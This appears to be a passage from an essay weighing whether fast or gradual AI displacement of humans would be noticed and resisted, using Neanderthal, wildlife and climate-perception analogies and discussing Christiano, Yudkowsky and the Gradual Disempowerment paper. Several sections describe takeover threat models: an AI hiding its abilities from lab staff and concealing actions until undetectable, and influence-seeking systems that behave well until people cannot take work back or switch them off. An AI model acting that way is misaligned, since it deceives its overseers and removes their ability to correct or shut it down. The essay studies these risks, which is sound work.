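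Others doubt that one or two years would be enough. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He suggested instead that companies wait at least 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait.

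Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the idea but found it too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

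Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would first stop AI research and development and then try to negotiate an international agreement. He and Amodei agree that speed is dangerous but disagree about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Nobody has done that yet, so neither can point to an earlier case.

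### Animals that met humans slowly or suddenly

Animals offer a partial test of this view. If speed makes displacement more dangerous, species that had a long time to adjust to humans should have fared better than those that met them suddenly.

Africa's large mammals seem to fit this view. In the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, kpurens points out that Africa lost few of them compared with other continents. Elephants, rhinoceroses and lions evolved there alongside hominins, whose hunting improved over a very long period. On other continents, extinctions followed soon after people arrived and mainly affected large mammals, including those that competed with humans directly or indirectly.

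The main rival explanation for the extinctions is climate. People spread through the Americas at around the same time as the large climatic changes at the end of the last ice age. kpurens replies that American animals had survived many similar changes without major losses, and that extinctions also followed human arrival in Australia and on Polynesian islands. This is good evidence that climate was not the only cause, but a changing climate may still have shrunk populations that hunters then wiped out.

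The survival of Africa's animals does not prove that slow contact saved them. The species most vulnerable to hominins may have died out much earlier, leaving only the hardier ones. Eurasian mammoths had lived alongside Neanderthals and earlier hominins for a very long time, yet they disappeared from the mainland after *Homo sapiens* spread there.

The moa of New Zealand are a clearer case of sudden contact. These large flightless birds had no experience of human hunters before Polynesian settlers arrived in about the thirteenth century, and they were probably extinct within about two hundred years. Climate is a weak explanation for their extinction, because moa had survived the much larger changes of the ice ages. People hunted them, took their eggs and burned their forests. This extinction was very fast, but it still took about seven human generations, which is slower than the changes that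 AI forecasters describe.

Great apes have declined within a single human lifetime. Grauer's gorilla, the largest kind of gorilla, lives only in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. An estimated 16,900 lived there before civil war reached the region in 1996. Armed miners then hunted gorillas and other animals for meat. In 2016, researchers estimated that 3,800 remained, a fall of 77 percent in one gorilla generation.

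The Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* reports that the estimate later rose to 6,800 because surveyors had reached previously inaccessible forests. The researchers used surveys from 2011 to 2019, according to *New Grauer's Gorilla Population Estimate* (2021). Andrew Plumptre, who led the study, explained in Salon's *An undercounted gorilla population yields hope for conservationists* (2021) that numbers had fallen less than feared, so the higher figure did not mean that the gorillas had recovered. Numbers were stable in the Oku forests but had declined in Kahuzi-Biega National Park, where rebels had been present for 20 to 25 years.

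Taken at face value, the two estimates imply a fall of about 60 percent since the war began, though the true figure may differ because the pre-war count could have missed some of the same remote forests. The delay in measuring this decline matters for the response condition. Conservationists already wanted to protect these gorillas, but they took two decades to produce the first analysis of the whole population since the war began, partly because armed groups made surveys dangerous. Protection could still make a difference, since surveyors at one well-protected site came across 40 percent more gorilla nests than before the war.

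The Bornean orangutan has also declined rapidly because people have cleared its forests for timber and plantations and killed the animals. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classified it as critically endangered in 2016. Orangutans usually give birth only once every seven or eight years, so a population can lose animals much faster than it replaces them.

The animal cases therefore only partly support the view. Sudden contact with humans often went badly for the animals, but the effects of speed are hard to separate from those of climate, hunting methods and slow breeding. The animals that did adjust relied on natural selection, which needs many generations. Moa and gorillas did not have enough generations to adjust this way, and people facing AI would have perhaps one.

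### Time that Neanderthals could not use

Neanderthals are the strongest counterexample to the idea that slow displacement is safe. They had thousands of years to adjust to *Homo sapiens*, far longer than the moa had, and they still disappeared. One reader of kpurens's post drew the same lesson from the whole human lineage. Many hominin species evolved over the past seven million years, often alongside one another, and only one is left. The reader blamed competition from humans. The evidence doesn't establish that, but the other species clearly died out despite a long shared history.

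If extra time helps only those who can respond, a slow decline may not have helped the Neanderthals, who may have had no way to detect it or stop it, although this is a reconstruction. If their numbers were already too small to withstand inbreeding and bad luck, another thousand years would mostly have exposed them to more bad luck. More time could still have helped through natural selection, as it may have helped African mammals, but selection does not necessarily preserve a population.

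People facing AI can use time deliberately to test a model, change how they train it, pass a law or refuse to deploy a system, and they can do some of these things within months. Speed therefore threatens them more than it would have threatened the Neanderthals, because it takes away time they could have used. But an extra year helps a great deal only if people already have something useful to do with it, which was the point of Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023.

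## The view that fast change is easier to notice and resist

The extra time that slow change allows helps only people who realise they need it. The speed of AI may therefore be partly an advantage, because people who lose something quickly will remember having had it. No single author makes this whole argument, which is reconstructed here from one about AI's economic effects and from research on how people perceive changes in weather and wildlife.

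### Within one memory

Displacement by AI could happen within a small part of one person's career. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Neanderthal replacement took so long that no individual could have seen more than a small part of it.

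AI also has identifiable makers. A small number of companies train the most capable models. Courts can order these companies to hand over documents, and legislatures can summon their executives. Nobody held a comparable position in the spread of *Homo sapiens*.

Fast harm tends to happen as a distinct event. The attack on Hugging Face had an attacker, a victim and a date, and Amodei cited it when he called on companies to slow down. If the same damage had been spread over thousands of minor faults, it would have been harder to cite.

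Speed only partly explains why displacement by AI might be easier to notice and resist than the slow replacement of earlier humans. AI would have identifiable makers even if it improved slowly, because it is an industrial product. Speed matters most for whether people remember what life was like before the change, and whether they see large effects while they can still do something about them.

### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

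Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) contains the best-known argument that AI's effects will be obvious before the most powerful systems exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky later responded to it passage by passage in a commentary published with a conversation between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, at which rate it takes more than two decades to double, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. In Bostrom's terms it would probably count as moderate.

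The argument has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent one.
2. The slightly less intelligent AI would already transform the world, with economic growth and military capabilities almost as great.
3. The most powerful systems will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already visibly disrupted.

Christiano imagines AI that is "merely very powerful" and raises growth to 50 percent a year, enough to double the economy in about 20 months. He expects it to take years for growth to rise from there to 100 percent. By the time incredibly powerful AI emerges, he writes, "probably everyone is already freaking out". The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly expects that everything would be "already really weird" before AI threatened human survival. It concludes that a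 slow takeoff is more likely to end well, but does not claim that it is safer in every respect.

Christiano's argument favours gradual progress over a sudden leap, so it supports only part of the view that fast change is easier to notice and resist. The upheaval he describes is fast enough for everyone to notice but slow enough to leave some years to respond.

Yudkowsky disputes the second step. He says an invention nearly always has technical forerunners, but they often have almost none of its effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none was a working aircraft that simply flew 80 percent slower. AI could have a similar threshold in its ability to hide its actions. A system that could conceal 95 percent of them might behave perfectly because it expected to be caught, and its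 operators would conclude that it was safe. Once it could conceal everything, it would no longer have that reason to hold back.

He also thinks regulation and reluctance would keep intermediate AI from transforming the economy. AI that designed vaccines in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because design is no longer what delays them. He expects growth to stay around 5 percent a year until the world ends abruptly.

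Recent history partly supports both of them. Companies sell AI systems to the public long before those systems could take control of anything, so forerunners do have visible effects, as Christiano expected. But the world economy is growing at nowhere near 19 percent a year. If superintelligence arrived within the next two or three years, there would be little time for a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's own definition.

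### How quickly the past drops out of view

The argument from memory depends on people comparing the present with a fairly distant past. For the weather, at least, they seem to use a very recent one. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets containing weather words for each county and week, then tested whether the number depended on how the temperature compared with the same week in 1981–1990 and in more recent years.

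People tweeted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. The effect wore off with repetition, and after more than five years in a row, unusually cold weeks in cold seasons no longer attracted extra comment. Unusual heat became unremarkable even sooner, though the estimate for heat is less precise. From the results for cold weather, Moore and colleagues calculated what people treat as normal:

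*normal temperature = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈*

Here *T₂* is the temperature two years ago, *T₃* the temperature three years ago, and so on. The weights *w* add up to one and are largest for temperatures from two to four years ago.

The formula implies that how much people notice a change depends more on its speed than on its total size. Suppose the remembered years lie four years back on average. If a place warms steadily by 3 degrees over a century, each year will seem only 0.12 degrees warmer than normal, even at the end. If it warms by 3 degrees in a decade, the tenth year will seem 1.2 degrees warmer than normal. A change that began and ended within the past two years would seem as large as it was, because every remembered year would come from before it. But nine years after the warming stopped, every remembered year would have the new temperature, so people would have to act on their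 surprise soon.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after they had stopped commenting on the temperatures.

This is strong evidence that people can lose track of a change within a small part of their lives, but weak evidence about how long they would take to get used to AI. Tweets record what people find worth mentioning rather than what they believe. Moore and colleagues also warn that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures, and a sudden wave of redundancies may be more like those disasters than like a gradual change in temperature.

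### The forgotten paddlefish

Communities can also forget when older members remember but don't tell younger ones. Fisheries scientists call this the shifting baseline. In *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities*, Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010) looked for it among people who fished the middle and lower Yangtze in China. They asked about the baiji, a river dolphin, and the Chinese paddlefish, which could reach seven metres. Both animals were very large and had nearly or completely disappeared.

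The researchers interviewed 599 people aged 22 to 90 and showed them photographs, according to Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010). About 90 percent had heard of the baiji, but only 66 percent had heard of the paddlefish. More than 70 percent of those under 40, and of those who had started fishing after 1995, did not know the paddlefish. Samuel Turvey told Mongabay that old fishermen would explain the best way to catch a paddlefish while a man in his thirties or forties, sitting a few metres away, had no idea what they were talking about.

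The paddlefish was economically important until the 1980s, but most younger fishers did not know of it when Turvey's team interviewed them in 2008, well under one human generation later. Mongabay (2020) reported on a later analysis of surveys and old records, which suggested that the fish was functionally extinct by 1993, with too few left to sustain the population, and completely extinct by 2010. In the Brazilian fishing town of Arraial do Cabo, 73 percent of older beach fishermen recognised that people had overfished a local shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*.

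But Turvey and colleagues found that Yangtze fishers of every age were strongly aware that the river was deteriorating and its resources were running out, though the younger ones did not know details such as which species used to live there. This awareness did not save the river. More than 90 percent of the fishers did not want their children to fish for a living, which was sensible for their families but did not help the paddlefish.

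The study supports the claim that people who live through a loss remember it, since the older fishers did. It also shows that their memory is of little use to others unless they pass it on. Changes in AI are easier to trace, because companies, journalists and users leave a dated record of what each model could do. Anyone can look up what a chatbot could do in 2022, whereas the young fishers depended on what older ones told them. But a new employee could not learn from this record what people in the same job used to decide for themselves.

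### Gradual change that looks sudden

People may notice a change more readily when it has a clear before and after. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 Americans about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of graphs.

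People who saw the freezing record gave the effect of climate change on the town an average rating of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, while those who saw temperatures gave it 6.6. The first group even thought the temperature had changed more, though they had not seen the temperatures. Records from five real lakes produced a similar result, with averages of 7.8 and 6.7.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested why. The underlying change was steady in every graph, yet 73 percent of those who saw the freezing record reported an abrupt shift in the pattern, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who reported such a shift also gave higher ratings for the effect of climate change.

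Liu and colleagues then built a statistical model that searches for the year in which one pattern gives way to another, and it tended to produce the same illusion. Temperatures vary a good deal from winter to winter, so the model can classify a small drift as ordinary variation. In a yes-or-no record, a run of winters without ice is harder to explain that way, so the model can classify it as the start of a new pattern.

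For AI, a benchmark score that gradually rises by a few points resembles the temperature graph. Yes-or-no facts, such as whether a model can pass a medical exam or whether a newspaper still employs translators, resemble the freezing graph. The study supports the idea that incidents and milestones help people see change, but it does not show that speed does, because both graphs covered the same 80 years and had equally strong, steady trends. Participants also saw the whole history at once, in a session of about two minutes, whereas people living through a change see it one year at a time. The difference in their responses was about one point on a rating scale, which does not show that anyone would act differently.

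American opinion on AI fits this pattern. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent in August 2023. In June 2025 it was 50 percent, although models had improved a great deal in between. One product that people could try for themselves may have changed more minds than two further years of progress. But the survey question is about feelings, not the pace of change, so someone who was already worried in 2023 could notice every later advance without changing their answer.

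### Between too slow and too fast

If fast change is easier to notice but leaves less time to respond, changes of intermediate speed should be the most manageable. A simple model shows which speeds these are. Suppose a loss proceeds steadily and becomes irreversible after *T* years. People notice it once a share *q* of it has happened, but only if that takes no more than *M* years, the longest period over which they can compare the present with the past. They then need *D* years to decide and act.

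They will notice only if *qT* is no greater than *M*, and they will respond in time only if the remaining *(1 − q)T* years are longer than *D*. Both conditions hold when

*D / (1 − q) < T ≤ M / q*

In the earlier invented example, a society needed ten years to agree on a policy and ten more to carry it out, so *D* is 20. If people can look back 40 years and notice a loss once a quarter of it has happened, they can save themselves when the loss takes between about 27 and 160 years.

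| Time until the loss is irreversible | Time for a quarter of it to happen | Do people notice? | Time left afterwards | Can they respond in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 1,250 years | No | 3,750 years | No, because nobody knows there is a need |
| 100 years | 25 years | Yes | 75 years | Yes |
| 20 years | 5 years | Yes | 15 years | No |
| 2 years | 6 months | Yes | 18 months | No |

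In this model, people easily notice a very fast loss, but they notice it too late. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, they might not notice it at all.

The middle range can also disappear. If people could look back only five years, roughly as they do with the weather, they would notice only losses that took 20 years or less. But they would have time to save themselves only if the loss took at least about 27 years, so no speed would be safe. If they prepared in advance and cut *D* from 20 years to five, they could cope with losses that took about 7 to 20 years. Good records raise the upper limit by making *M* longer, and careful monitoring widens the range at both ends by making *q* smaller.

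A steady loss would give people facing AI more time to respond than an accelerating one. If the total loss doubled every year, it would grow from a quarter to the whole in two years, even if the first quarter had taken decades. People who waited for unmistakable evidence would have only those two years to act. When change accelerates, the advantage of its being easier to notice therefore depends on whether people will respond to small, disputable signs.

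### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that people will not be willing to act on such signs. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

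According to Yudkowsky, each student tried to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expected that every sign of approaching AGI would be like the smoke. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other tasks that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has since done all of them, but there is no general agreement that AGI must be close.

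Experts have also failed in the past to warn that a new technology was near. By Yudkowsky's account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these forecasts because they failed, so they do not show how often expert forecasts fail.

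One reader of his essay pointed out that an unchanging forecast can be reasonable. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even when the next roll will be a one. If AI breakthroughs come in a similar way, even an excellent forecaster would give no warning.

The fire alarm argument is about the second stage of the response condition, when people decide what to do. The students noticed the smoke, so a faster and more conspicuous change would not necessarily have helped them. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Covid in his reply to Christiano. The whole world noticed the pandemic, yet American regulators kept to what he called a leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once their own people had supplies. He was right that institutions caused much of the delay. But regulators authorised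 the first vaccines within a year of the outbreak, although a new vaccine normally takes many years, so a visible emergency did speed them up considerably.

Readers of the essay suggested several ways around the problem. One said that people obey fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood, so governments and companies could decide in advance how they will respond to a particular event. The same reader wondered whether this missed the point, since people should already be leaving the building. Another proposed asking AI researchers what they would accept as an alarm and how much warning it would give, which would make it harder for them to dismiss the event later.

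People may also act without agreeing that AGI is near. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away can still want to stop AI systems from attacking other people's computers. The argument that fast change is easier to resist is stronger because it depends only on such warning shots, not on a date for AGI. But the warning shots may not come in time. One reader imagined that an "AI Chernobyl" would change public opinion, but added that a global catastrophe could happen without one.

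### Progress that outsiders cannot see

This view assumes that people can see how fast AI is improving. Yudkowsky points out that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, while everyone else judges from what they know themselves. For example, Fermi's reactor ran at the University of Chicago without most physicists knowing it existed, and most of the world first heard of nuclear weapons when one destroyed Hiroshima.

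In his commentary on "Takeoff speeds", he imagines a similar course for AI. A laboratory uses a system internally for a dozen experiments, including some that help build smaller models. Its successor is much better at improving itself. The staff debate whether to tell an outsider, decide against it, and give the new system ten times as much computing power. The system then works out that it should hide its abilities from the staff too. The public sees only the products the company chooses to release, so very rapid progress could look from outside like no progress at all.

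A reader who expected AI to take longer than Yudkowsky did replied that the lack of any published sign is still evidence, though weak, that no secret system exists. Secrecy also costs an AI company money, because keeping its best model to itself means giving up income that would help pay for the next one. The Manhattan Project didn't face this pressure, since the government paid for it and it had no customers. Competing AI companies therefore tend to make new abilities public, but usually some months after their own staff have begun to use them, and those months could be decisive in a fast takeoff.

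The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would shorten that delay, because they would see new models before the public did and could compare them with earlier ones. But a few evaluators are in much the same position as the students in the smoky room. Seeing a dangerous model early would help only if they were free to report it and someone had the power to act.

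## The view that AI displacement can also go unnoticed

An evaluator can report a dangerous model, but much of what people could lose to AI is harder to identify. For example, a bank might let software rank its loan applications, then let it reject the weakest ones, and later stop asking anyone to check. If most displacement happened in steps like these, it could take only a few years and still never provoke resistance. It would then resemble the replacement of Neanderthals, because the people being displaced might not know it.

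*Are We the New Neanderthals?*, an April 2026 essay on a personal blog, makes the comparison explicitly. Its author supposes that Neanderthals saw the *Homo sapiens* they met as only a slightly different kind of human, and that people now see AI as a helper that learns from them. The author calls the delay before anyone understands what is happening "recognition lag", but gives no evidence of what Neanderthals thought. Researchers who have developed the AI side of this view argue from economics and politics, so the link to Neanderthals is again a reconstruction.

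### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, with no sudden seizure of power. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
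2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
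6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes.

The second step matters most to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output has gone to labour for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. If AI did the work, the money would by default stop going mainly to workers, who would then have less influence over what companies produce. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but AI might take over the complex ones as well. Companies that insisted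 on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, so fewer could do those jobs if needed.

Wages might give no early warning of displacement. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on simulations by economists, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete.

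Culture has always depended on people to carry its ideas and customs. A custom that ruins the community practising it tends to disappear with that community, which limits how harmful customs can become. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could remove this limit. A small early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

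States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might also come to depend less on its citizens and ignore them more easily. If it also automated its police, it would escape the human check on its power that MacAskill and Moorhouse described.

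### How the pressure spreads

People who lose influence in one system might try to use another to win it back. For example, voters could make the government tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer relied on their taxes and had less and less reason to serve them. Asking the state to protect culture from AI would likewise give officials more control over what people read and watch. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did with its own profits for decades.

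Kulveit and colleagues cite this spreading pressure to explain why humans would "not necessarily" notice their displacement and coordinate to stop it. Their argument is mostly about coordination. People might see exactly what was happening and still fail to stop it, because every remedy depends on an institution under similar pressure. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compared people in this position to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

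The paper gives separate reasons why people might not notice their displacement at all. In "relative disempowerment", humans stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and growth hides the shift. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people struggle to meet even basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative kind to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but remain marginal within modern states. Researchers also have no outside standard for judging how well a whole society serves its members. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem in armed forces, where human control could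 decline too subtly for anyone to detect before humans had lost authority.

Gradual disempowerment, like other continuous change, could still be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who in 2024 saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying by 2050.

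### Good results that hide the loss

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, and that these can differ from what people want. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their control over resources. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might eventually suppress them. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while advisers manipulated them into thinking they were influencing the world.

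People would correct the early cases by choosing better measures. Christiano expects that the systems would eventually become too complex for human reasoning, and people would need AI to design the corrections too. His account is more troubling than Kulveit's about whether people would notice, because the indicators they relied on would wrongly show good results. For example, an official who tracked how many decisions companies had left to AI might be reading reports that AI had written.

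Christiano thinks there may never be a clear point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem and demand reforms, but the reforms would be poorly aimed. Experts would disagree because people really would be getting richer for a while. This is compatible with his prediction in "Takeoff speeds" that everyone would already be alarmed, because people can be frightened of AI in general without knowing which decisions they no longer control.

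The decline could also end abruptly. Christiano imagines AI systems that seek influence and behave well until society depends on them too heavily to recover from their failure. If engineers fixed every small fault, there might be no medium-sized failures to warn people before the catastrophe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared such systems to 100 billion employees. Once people had delegated that much work, they would have no other way to get it done, and the systems could stop people from taking the work back. But he also thinks that if progress is fast enough, the same failures are more likely to happen inside an AI laboratory than across the world. A quiet, society-wide decline therefore needs enough time for AI to spread.

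*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how that spread might look at work. AI systems first write emails and handle administration, then run complex projects, and later supervise whole departments and supply chains. Each step saves time or money. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. The paper calls this the "erosion of control". It also warns that automation may hit entire sectors at once. People would notice mass redundancies, but they could still miss the loss of human authority.

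### An office in three stages

A hypothetical insurance office shows how this could happen. Its 20 claims handlers settle 1,000 claims a week. Each works 35 hours, which allows 42 minutes per claim. In the first year, AI drafts the letters. In the second, it also recommends whether to pay, and a handler approves or rejects the recommendation. The company keeps only five handlers, who have ten and a half minutes per claim. In the third year, AI decides the claims, and two handlers deal with the 30 a week that customers appeal.

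| Stage | What a worker sees | What the manager sees | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | Less typing, and the same decisions to make | Faster letters from the same staff | A person decides every claim |
| AI recommends | Fewer colleagues, and suggestions that are usually right | Lower costs and more consistent decisions | A person approves every claim |
| AI decides | Only appeals, with over two hours for each | Most claims settled within minutes | Software decides, and a person hears every appeal |

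The company formally hands over authority to the software at the start of the third year, but most of it has moved by then. Suppose the handlers rejected 12 percent of the software's recommendations at the beginning of the second year and 2 percent by the end. The manager cannot tell from these figures whether the software got better or the handlers stopped reading the files. The regulator finds a human signature on every claim. An inspector could insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the handlers caught, but would first need a reason to be suspicious.

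The third year even looks like an improvement to anyone who inspects the appeals, since handlers never had two hours to spend on a claim before, but no human looks at the other 970 claims.

The fifteen people who lose their jobs in the second year notice, but they see five colleagues with good software doing the work of twenty, not a machine in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real chatbot use, similarly predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous systems. A handler who joins in the second year has never known the office to work any other way, which is a small example of the shifting baseline.

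After the first year, the company could switch off the drafting software and work more slowly. After the third year, it would have to hire and train 18 people while its rivals kept settling claims within minutes.

None of this is necessarily bad. If the software is accurate, customers get their money sooner. According to *Who's in Charge?*, deferring to AI is not disempowering in itself, but it can become so depending on how it affects people's beliefs, values and actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a similar test for whole societies. People delegate decisions all the time, and this endangers humanity only if they permanently lose the ability to change the arrangement. This office is still safe by that test, because its owners can replace the software, a regulator can forbid it and customers can sue. It would be much less safe if the regulator and the courts had gone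 through the same three stages.

In the earlier model of noticing, *q* was the share of a loss that has to happen before people recognise it. The view that displacement could pass unnoticed means that *q* is close to one. Suppose people notice only when 90 percent of their influence has gone, can look back 40 years and need 20 years to respond. They would notice the loss only if it took less than about 44 years in total, but they would have time to respond only if it took more than 200. Even if they could respond in five years, the loss would have to take more than 50, so no speed would be safe in either case.

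The decline of the Neanderthals and displacement by AI could both go unnoticed, but mostly for different reasons. Neanderthals could have missed their decline because it lasted far longer than anyone's memory. People could lose their influence over AI within a few years and not notice because they were watching the wrong things. They can correct that by watching different things, but Neanderthals could not have lived long enough to see their decline.

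### Jedlička's case for resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios are implausible because they ignore how often people have fought back against disruptive technology. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, as well as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller AI harms accumulating until some event triggers a collapse. In his view, both accounts treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers, and they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would limit it.

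He first argues that people act on what they believe is happening, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Likewise, the public could turn against AI if it blamed AI for redundancies, even if bad management had caused them.

Beliefs can then lead to organised action. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. AI has already prompted hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and union action by Hollywood writers. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom to it.

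Institutions would also cause AI's effects to differ between societies. An early decision can be hard to undo, as when a British law of 1846 set the gauge for railways. Choices about whether companies release their models openly could have similarly lasting effects. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform or global.

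His last mechanisms are psychological. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and adults may come to defend AI companions they love. Others may rebel, because people often try to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking away, a response psychologists call reactance.

Together, these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that is caused by the expectation of transformative AI and is powerful enough to redirect the technology. This change could come before the technology does, in which case predicting AI dominance might prevent it.

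Jedlička makes it hard to believe that society as a whole would fail to react. His point about different countries also matters, because a country that kept people in charge would give others something to compare themselves with. But he exaggerates how passive people are in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses regulation, taxes on AI and stronger democratic procedures. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but warn that countries which restrain AI may fall behind those that do not. Jedlička does not show that this disadvantage would be small. Mechanised weaving spread even though the Luddites understood what was happening to them.

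His critique also applies better to lost jobs than to lost decisions. Fifteen redundancies in the insurance office might start a strike, but nobody would strike when approving recommendations became a formality, because handlers who could still reject any recommendation would not feel they had lost a freedom. Two of his mechanisms also support the view he attacks, since early choices that are hard to undo make displacement harder to reverse, and attachment to AI makes people less willing to try to reverse it.

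Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out without warning. The outcome would then depend on whether institutions still needed people when the unrest came. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023 because the studios could not make their programmes without writers. The two remaining claims handlers would have less leverage, because a strike would only delay 30 appeals a week.

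### Barnett's case for a peaceful decline

Losing influence might also do people little harm. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution, yet individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off and most other people gained. He argued that humans and AI systems could likewise benefit from trade, and that people without jobs could live on property and investments, as many retired people do. The law would protect them, as it now protects individuals from the far greater combined strength of everyone else. AI systems might also deserve moral consideration, in which case Barnett thinks a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth pursuing even if humans had less power in it.

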